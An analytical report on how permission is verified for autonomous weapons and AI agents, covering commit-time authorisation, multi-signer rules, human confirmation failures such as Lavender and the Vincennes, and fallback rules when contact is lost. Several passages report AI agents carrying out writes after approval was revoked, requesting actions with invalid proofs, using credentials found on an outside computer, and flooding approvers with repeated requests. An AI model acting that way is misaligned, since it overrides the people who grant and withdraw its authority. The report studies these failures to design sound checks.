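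This design protects secrets fairly well, because the state keeps the video and the organisation holds only fingerprints that reveal nothing about it. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) suggests waiting months before requesting a record, so that disclosing it no longer affects the fighting. The organisation could choose attacks to check at random or follow up suspicious ones, such as a swarm attack that would have needed an unrealistic number of operators.

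Inspection is harder because states would have to register every remotely controlled weapon, fit it with a box and let inspectors in regularly. An unregistered drone would leave no fingerprint, and investigators would first have to find out whose it was. Gubrud and Altmann also concede that it is difficult to prove that a command came from a particular person. An officer can lend someone a key. A video of a hand pressing a button does not show whether the operator had judged the target or just accepted the computer's suggestion, although a record of her screen would at least show what information she had.

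The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". Altmann largely agrees when it comes to a weapon's capabilities, and proposes verifying individual attacks instead, which is much more manageable. But he acknowledges that nobody has systematically studied how a state might cheat, and that weapons that destroy themselves on impact need separate rules. He considers the technology cheap and political will the main obstacle. The fingerprints and boxes could plausibly be cheap, but he doesn't estimate the cost of regular inspections.

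### Real approvals that do not cover the act

An approval with a genuine signature may still not permit the agent's action. It may have expired, or the signer may have revoked it or given it for a different action.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published security flaws, all since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In each case, a user or a policy had approved one thing and the product did another. In 12 of them, nothing had changed since the approval. For example, one product showed the user a command without some of its arguments, and another ran an approved command in a different directory. In the other five, the product relied on an approval after something had changed, such as by running a script whose contents were different from when the user approved it. Thirteen of the 17 flaws concern OpenClaw, so the collection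 can't be used to estimate how often such flaws occur.

Separate signatures can cause the same problem. Bucci and colleagues describe a deployed system that signed a permission and the request to use it as separate documents. An attacker attached a different request to a valid permission, and both signatures were still correct. The developers fixed this with a single signature that covered both documents.

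### Five conditions at the moment of effect

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is *commit-time authorisation*. The service that makes a change checks the permission in the same indivisible step, so nothing can happen between the check and the change. The check has five parts, which Santos-Grueiro calls grant, premise, dependency, binding and eligibility.

The table works through the paper's main example, in which an agent prepares to deploy a new version of a program and the owner then revokes the only approval. The tests and the possible cancellation are added here for illustration.

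| Condition | Question | When the agent prepares | When the deployment would take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Is there a live approval for exactly this deployment? | yes | no |
| Premise | Are the facts behind the approval, such as the program's version, still the same? | yes | yes |
| Dependency | Have the required tests finished? | yes | yes |
| Binding | Does the request match what the approval names? | yes | yes |
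| Eligibility | Is this line of work still open, with nobody having cancelled it? | yes | yes |

Many services check only whether the file or record has changed since the agent last read it. Here the file has not changed, so such a service deploys it and reports success. A service that checks all five conditions refuses the deployment unless another valid approval covers it.

All five answers must also belong to the same approval. Suppose approval 3 allows a change to version 7 of a support ticket. Someone edits the ticket, creating version 8, and the owner issues approval 4 for that version but then revokes approval 4. A program that checks each fact separately finds that approval 3 is still live and that approval 4 matches the current version, although nobody permits a change to version 8. To prevent this, every signed claim must name the approval it belongs to. So far this mix-up has appeared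 only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed.

Checking the approval and making the change cannot be one indivisible step if separate services handle them. Instead, the approval service issues a short-lived, single-use reservation for that exact change. Revoking the approval does not cancel a reservation already issued, so a withdrawn permission can still have an effect until the reservation expires. In tests on cloud servers, with each worker changing a different record, about 96% of changes succeeded with reservations that lasted 0.1 seconds, and nearly all did with 0.3 seconds. This delay can therefore be very short between well-connected servers. But a drone that expects to be out of contact for an hour needs a token that lasts an hour, and the commander cannot cancel it during that time.

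### What the tests showed

LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, can pause an agent's request until a person approves it. When it resumes, it runs the request without checking whether the approval still applies. Santos-Grueiro had five models attempt tasks on a ticket system in which an owner changed something the approval depended on. In the 23 of 25 runs that reached this change, unmodified LangChain carried out all 28 writes without authority. With an added check, it refused all 28. The models had no turn between the owner's change and the write, so a more careful model would not have prevented the unauthorized writes.

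In another experiment, the models did get a chance to react. Their instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions held, and an owner withdrew or altered something midway. The table shows how often each model completed the task without authority when no gate stopped it.

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Could look up the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
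| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's service refused many requests. The three strongest models nearly always followed a notice, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly checked the status when it had to request it. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures in the trials with notices happened because it sent the write together with the preparation, before any notice could arrive.

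The service with the full check made no unauthorised changes, but this follows from its design, since the gate and the scoring applied the same rule. The results on blocked writes and delay are more informative. The check let through every write in the runs where nothing had changed. In separate timing tests, the whole procedure with a reservation took about 50 milliseconds, on average less than one millisecond longer than with a simpler program that enforced the same policy. But in the LangChain tests the policy tied each approval to the whole ticket, so the gate also blocked writes after someone had edited a field that the agent had never read.

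An agent's work can still be useful after a refusal. In a set of programming tasks, an owner secretly revoked permission to publish to the live system. Without a check on the approval, three of the models published there in all 12 runs, and their code passed its tests each time. With the check, they never published to the live system, and in 11 of 12 runs they published to a test system instead, as they had been instructed to do if they lost permission.

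Santos-Grueiro's guarantee holds only if the policy lists every relevant fact, the issuers of approvals are honest, and every change goes through the check. The first assumption is probably the weakest. A competing project built its own version of the method and reported that it let through 44.5% invalid changes. Santos-Grueiro replies that this version used a different policy and that the tests covered further requirements. Both accounts can be right, because the check cannot enforce a condition that its policy omits.

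### Permissions that need several signers

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, separate three relations that are easy to confuse when several agents work together: who can send a message to whom, whose signatures authorise an action, and who can ask a tool to carry it out. In their example, an agent can forward the claim that somebody has approved a $100 expense without having any right to approve or pay it.

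If the rule requires signatures from any two of three managers, one dishonest manager cannot authorise a false claim, but two can. Zhu and colleagues call the smallest number of signers who could do so the *authority cut*. If *Q* stands for any group of signers whose joint approval is enough, the authority cut is the size of the smallest such group:

*κ* = min |*Q*|.

Rules with the same authority cut can still differ in practice. Suppose a thief has a 1% chance of obtaining each signer's key, each signer is reachable 90% of the time, and all these events are independent.

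| Rule | Authority cut | Thief gets enough keys | Enough signers are reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named signer | 1 | 1% | 90% |
| Two named signers | 2 | 0.01% | 81% |
| Any two of three | 2 | 0.03% | 97% |

The two-of-three rule is much safer than a single signer and more likely to produce an answer. But this assumes the keys are stored separately. If the three managers keep their keys on one server, one break-in exposes all of them, which is another common-cause failure. The rule also assumes that the signers are interchangeable. If a commander signs for the release and a legal adviser for the estimate of civilian harm, the drone needs both signatures, and a second officer's signature cannot replace the adviser's.

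In one of the experiments, models received an invalid proof of permission. Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick still requested the protected action in 52% and 54% of trials, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in less than 1%. The tool checked the signatures and carried out none of the requests. As with Santos-Grueiro's gate, this result follows from the tool's design, and it shows that a sound gate can block unauthorized actions even when a model requests them.

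The gate did not protect against false claims with valid signatures. In a test with Llama alone, no false claim led to an action when there were too few dishonest signers to meet the signature requirement, but every false claim did when there were enough. Requiring more signatures may also make some models less likely to act. Under the two-of-three rule, Claude Sonnet 5 acted on only 0.8% of true claims.

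### What a signature cannot establish

A signature proves that the holder of a key approved a statement. If the commander signs that civilian harm will not be excessive, the signature gives the drone good evidence that she made that judgement, but she may have made it badly or from an old photograph. Signatures may even make a false claim more persuasive. In an earlier experiment by Zhu and colleagues, adding authenticated authority to a message raised the rate at which Claude chose the protected action by 33 to 42 percentage points when the claim was false and by a similar amount when it was true, so it did not help the model tell true claims from false ones.

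Signed evidence also depends on keeping the signing key secure. Birkholz and colleagues warn that anyone who obtains a device's key, or interferes with the factory process that installs it, can forge the device's evidence. Encrypting the key on its way to the device requires another key that somebody must already have installed securely, so security eventually relies on physical protection and trustworthy staff. With AI agents, the agent itself may misuse the key, since Mythos 5 used credentials that it came across on an outside computer. If an agent can read the key that signs its approvals, it can certify its own permission with a valid signature.

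Finally, an agent must sometimes be able to reach whoever signs its evidence. In RFC 9334's passport model, a device gets a signed result from a verifier in advance and shows it to each relying party, so the relying party need not contact the verifier. But the device cannot get or renew a result while the verifier is unavailable, and a result it already has may be out of date. Designers can choose long-lived tokens that keep working without a connection or short-lived ones that expire soon after permission is withdrawn, but no signature scheme provides both benefits at once.

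### Official standards in late 2026

By late 2026 official work on standards for authorising AI agents was still at an early stage. In February the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's standards agency, published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). It proposes a project to adapt existing identity and access management methods to agents, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Much of the paper consists of questions, such as what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how organisations should issue, update and revoke its keys.

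The paper drew more than 600 responses. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an undated announcement of a conference session about those responses, describes the demonstration project as still planned.

The IETF's work on attestation is more developed but covers a narrower problem. RFC 9334 is an informational document, not a standard that products must follow. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (IETF draft, May 2026) gives two options for the nonce, in which the relying party either creates it or checks the one in the evidence. Neither document specifies how to prove that a person still wants an agent to act.

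Existing standards such as OAuth, which lets a user give an application limited access to an account, provide a basis for delegation. But they don't specify how a service should find out, at the moment of action, whether the person behind a permission can still confirm or withdraw it. Bucci and colleagues regard this as the main gap. The proposal to fill it is only an editor's draft.

Agents most obviously need a common way to prove permission when they make payments, and companies have moved faster there than in other areas. In *SoK*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed agent payment protocols early that year and found that most were drafts, proposals or tied to one company's platform. They considered the Machine Payments Protocol, by the payment companies Stripe and Tempo, the most mature because it was already running on a live network.

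## Confirmation by a human

*Human confirmation* is a person's decision on a specific action, required before the action happens. Many systems still treat this approval as the last safeguard, but a signature shows only that somebody approved the action, not that they examined it first. If an officer approves the patrol drone's strikes based only on the drone's own report, her approval adds no new evidence.

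Her yes counts as a check only if

- it concerns this action,
- it rests on evidence that the drone did not select,
- she has time to examine the evidence, and
- she can say no.

If an operator approves strikes in the morning on every radar the drone may find that day, her approval does not concern any particular strike. If the drone sends her a single picture, cropped to the radar, she can't see the school next to it. Ten seconds is too short for her to compare the picture with a map. She can't really say no if the drone strikes when she doesn't answer, or if her superiors count each refusal against her.

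A reviewer who approves everything may have received only sound requests, so her refusal rate alone reveals little. A better test is to slip in a request she should refuse and see whether she does.

### Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

The best-known dispute over this kind of confirmation is about how the Israeli army chose targets in Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They described Lavender as a machine-learning program that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. People above a certain score became potential targets.

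The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that the program was right in 90% of cases. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. An officer identified as B. described his own added value as "zero". He said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, only to check by voice that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks.

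A second program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people on the list and alerted a targeting officer when one of them came home. The officer then marked the house for bombing. The homecoming was the trigger condition, and the permission dated from an earlier step. The officers said that houses were sometimes bombed when the target was not inside, because nobody had verified the target's location in real time.

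The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian, denying that it uses any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

| | Officers' account | Army's account |
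|---|---|---|
| Concerns this action | In part: a look at each person, but sometimes no check that he was at home | Yes: an individual assessment of each target |
| Evidence the program did not select | A voice, to establish the person's sex | An analyst's independent examination |
| Time | About 20 seconds | Not stated |
| Can be a no | Yes, if the voice was a woman's | Yes, if the target does not meet the legal definition |

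If the officers are right, the voice was separate evidence that the speaker was a man, but not that he was the intended target. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that a militant had given to a son, a brother or some other man. All of those men would have passed a check for a male voice.

The 90% figure also describes the list as a whole, not any one person on it. If the sample contained 300 people, the true error rate was probably between 7% and 13%. At a 10% error rate, 3,700 of the 37,000 people Lavender marked at its peak would have been wrongly marked, though not necessarily attacked. The number may be higher, because B. said the army lowered the threshold on days when it ran short of targets, which generally lets in more mistakes.

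The working day also left time for longer checks. B. said he handled dozens of targets a day, and 60 checks of 20 seconds each take only 20 minutes. Another officer defended the practice by saying that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time and that the army accepted the margin of error. The practice should therefore be judged as a decision to do without a check. The lawyer Agenjo (2024) argues in *Lavender Unveiled* that such a procedure removes human judgement while keeping a human in the process.

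Outsiders can't determine which account is right. Human Rights Watch (2024) confirmed that the army uses a tool with the alert function of "Where's Daddy?", but could not document when or where. It also describes a 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at the army's signals intelligence unit explained a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The presentation is hard to reconcile with the army's blanket denial, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) calls the reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect", citing later press reporting. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that nobody can fully assess the claims without access to the army's systems. Both accounts could be partly true if directives require an examination that officers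 skipped in the first weeks of the war.

### A time budget

How long a reviewer can spend on each target depends on the number of reviewers, the hours they work and the number of targets. If *n* reviewers each work *T* seconds and share *N* targets, each target gets

*t* = *nT* / *N*.

For 1,000 targets in 24 hours, this gives:

| Reviewers | If they work all 24 hours | If each works 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
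| 1 | 86 seconds | 29 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 100 | 2.4 hours | 48 minutes |

If two people have to examine every target separately, each of them gets half as long.

This calculation is hypothetical, but the number of targets is realistic. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of its 2026 operation. The claim does not include how many people reviewed the targets, and staff may have examined many of them weeks before the war.

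Targeting software tends to increase the number of targets while reducing the number of people who work on them. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and helps identify targets, needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. If all 20 spent an eight-hour shift reviewing 1,000 targets, each target would get just under ten minutes of one person's time. That may be enough to compare a tank's position in two images, but probably not to find out who lives in a house.

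A person needs time to confirm a report even when the evidence is good. The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship, for instance, had time to go back to the report.

### The crew of the Vincennes

The person in the system can also fail. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighter aircraft also used. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and believed it was descending towards them. The captain, William Rogers, ordered two missiles fired at it, which killed all 290 people on board.

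The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a review by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which notes that the Aegis combat system on the ship that shot down the airliner had collected accurate data. The ship's radar data showed the airliner climbing, but a crew member reported falling altitude 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire. Three others agreed with him, though it is unclear whether they reached that conclusion independently.

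The investigators could not explain the mistake. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, attributes it to a change of track number. Rogers asked about the aircraft under track number 4474, but by then the computer had filed the airliner under 4131 and given 4474 to an American jet descending far away over the Gulf of Oman. The answer he got was true, but it was about the wrong aircraft. The crew's confirmation therefore failed the most basic of the four tests, and reading the altitude of track 4474 more carefully would not have helped.

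David Carlson, commanding the nearby frigate Sides, concluded that the aircraft was a civilian airliner because it was climbing steadily and giving off none of a fighter's radar emissions. He assumed that the crew of the Vincennes, who had better radar, knew more, so he kept his conclusion to himself.

The chairman thought it unlikely that the wrong altitude alone decided whether the ship fired, since an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Rogers had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the possible threat, he was in the middle of a gun battle, and his radio warnings went unanswered. The chairman still recommended that the ship's large display show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and that a senior member of the team confirm important reports.

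Kahn and colleagues cite the case as one in which the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of a civilian airliner. The chairman's review contradicts this, stating that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types and that people still had to make that judgement. The record supports the narrower claim that Aegis measured the altitude correctly and people reported it wrongly. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made the opposite mistake by trusting a wrong classification, while Stanislav Petrov rightly distrusted one in 1983. Always favouring the person, or always favouring the machine, would have been wrong in at least one of these cases.

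### Experiments on deference

Psychologists call excessive reliance on a machine's output *automation bias*. It can lead people to follow bad advice, or to miss a problem because no alarm went off. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternatives.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants in a simulation decided whether the figures they saw were enemy fighters or civilians. A robot then gave its opinion, and participants reversed their identifications when it disagreed. The robot disagreed at random, so its opinion contained no information and each reversal was pure deference. Whether the robot was physically present or on a screen made no difference, though in a second experiment people trusted the most human-like version modestly more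 than the least human-like one.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to identify a target. The cadets then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were similar in age and education. The cadets were less prone to either kind of error, and their trust in the algorithm better matched its reliability.

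This is encouraging but not fully reassuring. The cadets were answering a survey that took about 12 minutes, not defending a ship, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. The researchers credit military education and experience with AI for the difference, but concede that they can't prove it. People who apply to West Point may also differ from other students. And cadets who are less prone to defer than the public can still defer.

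According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more automation bias errors when the automation is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. This fits B.'s account that officers checked Lavender's results at first and stopped once it seemed to be right most of the time.

A more accurate program can be the better choice even if its reviewer catches a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose one program is wrong about 10% of targets and its reviewer catches half of the mistakes, leaving 5%. Another is wrong about 2%, and its reviewer, who has come to trust it because of its record, catches only a tenth of the mistakes, leaving 1.8%. The second arrangement is safer, but almost none of that safety comes from the reviewer, so an army that described her as its safeguard would mislead its critics and perhaps itself.

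### What users approve

Programming agents ask for confirmation far more often than weapons do. Anthropic has reported that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may be harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The company's experiment with paid testers is more informative, because by the company's figures about 86% of them approved the dangerous command they received. People working on their own files might take more care than the testers did, or they might take less after the hundredth request of the day.

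Some confirmations fail because the wrong person gives them. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a case from an earlier study in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both times, the person who had requested the reset confirmed it, but that person did not own the system.

### Matching the display to the action

Even a careful user can only judge what she sees. If the agent writes the text of its own request, she approves the agent's description, which may not match the action that follows. Kodathala and colleagues therefore hold that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent could not have produced the approval and the approval commits to exactly the action that will run. European payment rules similarly require the code with which a customer approves an online payment to be tied to the amount and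 payee she sees, and the code becomes invalid if either changes.

Agent Step-Up places a *gateway* between the agent and its tools, on a computer the agent can't reach. Suppose a user has asked her agent to email a report to her boss.

1. The agent sends the gateway the complete command, with every recipient.
2. The gateway puts the command into a standard form, stores it and calculates its fingerprint.
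3. If the policy calls for confirmation, the gateway sends a card to the user's phone. It generates the card from the stored command, and shows the agent's explanation separately, marked as untrusted.
4. If she approves, her phone signs a message that contains the fingerprint.
5. The gateway carries out the stored command once. If the agent submits a different one in the meantime, nothing runs.

In another version of this example, the email would also go to someone the user had never mentioned, and the agent's description left that out. Fifteen language models played the part of the approver. All 15 approved the request when they read the agent's description and refused it when they read the gateway's card. Across all the tests, the card raised the share of bad requests the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, mostly because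 of placeholder text in the test material.

The card gives an approver better evidence, but no people took part in these tests, so the results don't show whether a tired user would read it. A second device had no measurable benefit over a trusted display on the same computer.

The design also did little to protect a no. If an agent keeps sending requests, a person who refuses the first may give in to a later one. Suppose she wrongly approves any single request with a probability of 5%, independently each time. The chance that she approves at least one of *n* requests is

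1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 64% for 20 requests. Against a simulated person, such flooding still succeeded between 45% and 60% of the time, even though the gateway limits how many requests an agent can make. Commercial and open-source toolkits do worse. None of the seven in which the researchers could measure this had any limit within a single run. In four of the eight toolkits where they could test the link between approval and action, something could still change the action after the user had approved it.

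### Rules that require two people

Some rules require a second person. In the American land-based missile force, two officers must each authenticate a launch order and turn their switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to operate. The wider two-person rule for nuclear weapons requires each person to be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step by the other.

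This guards well against a rogue officer or a forged order. But the two officers read the same message and check only an authority condition, whether the order is genuine. The president can give the order alone, and the officers don't judge whether an attack on the United States is under way or whether a launch is wise.

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, which requires two people to confirm a biometric match separately, concerns a physical condition instead. The second person therefore needs other evidence much more than the missile officers do, but the article does not require her to have any. It also allows EU or national law to waive the requirement for a second person as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can deprive someone of their liberty.

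The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so an army that used face recognition to select a person for a strike would not need even one confirmation under the Act. The general law of war still applies, but it does not specify a number of reviewers.

Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, says that British defence officials may lift the requirement that humans always choose targets. One of them argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries are having similar debates. An American special operations officer, by contrast, urged care to ensure that AI "will deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

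### Is confirmation too slow?

The British official's argument is strongest when the enemy controls how much time there is to decide. If 30 missiles reach a ship within a minute, the crew has two seconds for each, and a crew that insisted on confirming every shot would probably lose the ship. An enemy who knew of such a rule could also exploit it by firing more missiles than the crew had time to confirm shots against.

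The argument that there is no time for human confirmation is much weaker for attacks that the commander plans. A man asleep at home at two in the morning will usually still be there ten minutes later, which leaves time to check the target. According to the officers who described "Where's Daddy?", the deadline came from the army's choice to strike people when they came home, and from superiors who demanded more targets. If software finds targets a hundred times faster than before, commanders can use some of the time saved to check them, or strike fewer.

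The fact that adversaries skip the check also doesn't prove that they gain by it. A force that strikes 1,000 targets a day and gets 10% of them wrong makes 100 strikes a day on people and places of no military value. Whether a slower force with fewer mistakes would do better depends on the war, and the official's remark is not evidence either way.

Supporters of confirmation also have to concede that a 20-second look takes time, catches little, and lets everyone involved assume that somebody else has done the judging. If a force won't give its reviewers time and evidence of their own, it would be more honest to remove the confirmation step and treat the strikes as delegated discretion, with a named commander who is accountable for narrow limits on place, time and type of target. The article in Homeland Security News Wire argues that a human in the loop is not sufficient for weapons that continue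 to learn after deployment. It calls for limits on where and when they operate, constant monitoring and a reliable way to switch them off.

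## Acting when the authority cannot be reached

A commander can recall a weapon only while her signals reach it. Suppose the patrol drone's link fails just after she gives her release at noon, and the drone finds its target radar at one o'clock. She may still want the strike or may have withdrawn the release, but the drone receives no signal in either case. If it holds fire and she did want the strike, the radar may help shoot down one of her aircraft. This is the strongest practical case for self-certification, because nobody else is available to judge whether the drone still has permission, and waiting can do harm.

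### Which way a gate fails

A gate that cannot make its check either fails closed and blocks the action, or fails open and allows it. Air pressure holds a train's brakes off, so a burst hose stops the train. A bank vault stays shut when the power fails, but the electric lock on a fire exit releases, because trapping people inside is worse than leaving the door unlocked.

Designers can choose a separate default for each action a machine might take when it cannot reach the authority. A drone that loses its link, for example, might keep its weapon locked but fly home without asking anyone.

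A weapon that aborts its attack still carries its explosive, so its design also has to specify what happens to that explosive. OSW, a research institute in Warsaw, reports that on 5 June a Ukrainian sea drone exploded in the Romanian port of Constanța, where it had got stuck in an anti-pollution barrier. Nobody was hurt. Ukraine's navy blamed Russian electronic warfare, and Romania had received word that the drone was out of control.

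### A rule for acting without contact

Let *q* be the chance that permission has lapsed, *V* the value of acting with permission and *L* the harm of acting without it. Both *V* and *L* are measured against holding fire. Acting is worth the risk only if

(1 − *q*)*V* > *qL*.

Suppose *q* is 0.05, *V* is 1 and *L* is 50, perhaps because friendly troops may have moved in beside the radar. The left side is 0.95 and the right side is 2.5, so the drone should hold fire, even though it is 95% likely to have permission. If the radar stands alone in a desert and *L* is only 10, the right side falls to 0.5 and the drone should strike. At *q* = 0.05, the drone should strike only if *L* is less than 19 times *V*.

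The chance of a lapse grows with time since the last contact. If the commander withdraws her release with a probability of 5% in any hour, then after *t* hours

*q* = 1 − 0.95ᵗ.

The table gives the answer after one hour, and the time after which the drone should no longer strike.

| Harm *L* (with *V* = 1) | (1 − *q*)*V* after one hour | *qL* after one hour | Answer after one hour | Strike allowed until |
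|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 2.50 | hold | 23 minutes |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.50 | strike | 1 hour 51 minutes |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | strike | 13.5 hours |

*V* is easy to overstate. If the drone or another aircraft can attack the radar tomorrow, *V* is only the value lost by waiting a day. At a *V* of 0.1, the drone should hold fire after an hour even when *L* is 10. The rule accounts only for consequences, and an attack that the law of war forbids stays forbidden however large *V* is.

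A drone that estimated these numbers itself would again be certifying its own permission. Its estimates could also shift easily. Claude Mythos 5, for example, put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered that estimate as soon as researchers questioned it. With *L* at 50, lowering the estimate from 5% to 1% changes the decision from hold to strike. The commander can avoid this problem by fixing *V*, *L* and the hourly rate before launch, so that the drone only has to read a clock.

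### Silence that an enemy can cause

The calculation so far assumes that links fail at random. In war they often fail because someone is jamming them, and jamming tends to coincide with events that change orders. For example, when friendly troops enter the area, the enemy may jam their radios, and the commander may withdraw her release because the troops are there.

Suppose the link fails on 60% of flights on which she has withdrawn the release, but on only 10% of the others. If *q* is 5% before the link fails, it rises to 24% afterwards, by the formula used earlier for false triggers. The drone should then hold fire even when *L* is 10.

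An enemy can also jam communications to exploit whichever default the drone has. If the drone aborts when it loses contact, jamming protects the radar. If it carries on, jamming prevents the commander from recalling it, so it may hit her own troops or a target she has ruled out. She could make the drone harder to fool by having it treat jamming as a sign of danger rather than an ordinary fault, but jamming would then protect the radar more effectively.

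### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system in which silence counted as evidence of an attack. Perimeter, which entered service in 1985, was meant to ensure retaliation if an American strike killed everyone entitled to order it. The fullest account comes from Valery Yarynich, a colonel in the Soviet missile forces who had worked on it. After the Cold War he described it to Bruce Blair and to the journalist David Hoffman. By that account, it worked as follows:

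1. In a crisis, the high command activated the system, which was otherwise dormant.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, shaking ground, radiation and sudden changes in air pressure.
3. If there were such signs, the system checked its communications with the General Staff. A working line meant that somebody could still give orders, so the system left the decision to them.
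4. If the lines were dead, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If the officers went ahead, they launched command rockets, which would fly across the country and transmit the launch order to the remaining nuclear missiles.

The design allowed a launch only if the leaders had granted permission beforehand, the sensors indicated nuclear explosions, and the lines to the General Staff were silent. Requiring several signs guarded against false alarms such as a cut cable, which would cause silence without a flash, or an earthquake, which would shake the ground without producing radiation. But the signs were not fully independent. A single nuclear explosion in Moscow, even an accident with a Soviet weapon, could have set off the sensors and destroyed the lines at the same time. The officers in the bunker would then have had to recognise the common cause from the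 same instruments whose readings had given them authority to launch.

Yarynich thought Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely. A leader with an uncertain warning could activate the system and wait, because retaliation no longer depended on his surviving the next half-hour. In the decision rule, this reduced the value of launching at once. The argument is plausible, but it requires a leader to trust the system in such a crisis, which no leader ever had to do.

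The Soviet Perimeter system certainly existed. In a test in November 1984, a command rocket transmitted an order and a missile took off in response, and in 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still on duty. Its nickname, the "Dead Hand", comes from the legend that it was a computer that could destroy the world unaided. The legend has some basis, because some Soviet veterans described an automatic launch system in interviews with American researchers in the early 1990s. Hoffman, however, concluded that the Soviets had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. The evidence that the duty officers had a role is mainly testimony, and outsiders can't tell whether today's version still includes them.

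### The letters of last resort

Britain keeps at least one submarine with nuclear missiles hidden at sea. New prime ministers write a letter by hand to the commander of each of the four submarines, with instructions in case a nuclear attack has destroyed the government. Each letter stays in a safe on board, and officials destroy it unopened when the prime minister leaves office. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, the usual options are to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use the commander's own judgement, or to put the submarine under an ally's command.

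Before opening the safe, the commander has to conclude that the state has gone. The procedure is secret, but Hennessy has reported that one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. Nobody outside knows how much this check counts. It would be sensible, because the BBC's transmitters are separate from the navy's. But a broken aerial on the submarine would cut off both, so the crew would also need to check whether they could still receive foreign stations.

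If the letter orders the commander to retaliate, or not to, it settles the authority condition in advance. The commander then has to establish only one fact, whether anyone in London can still give orders. If the letter leaves the choice to the commander, one officer has to make an extremely difficult value judgement, perhaps knowing very little about what has happened ashore.

Unlike a drone with an hour's fuel, the submarine can wait, because it is hidden and can stay at sea for weeks. Another day of listening does little harm, while a mistaken launch could start the war that the weapons are meant to prevent. With *L* that large, the decision rule favours gathering evidence until almost no doubt remains. The crew must also be able to fire without a code from London. A permissive action link that needed such a code would make the letters useless, so Britain relies on the discipline of its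 officers instead.

### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers with nobody controlling them. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed his claim.

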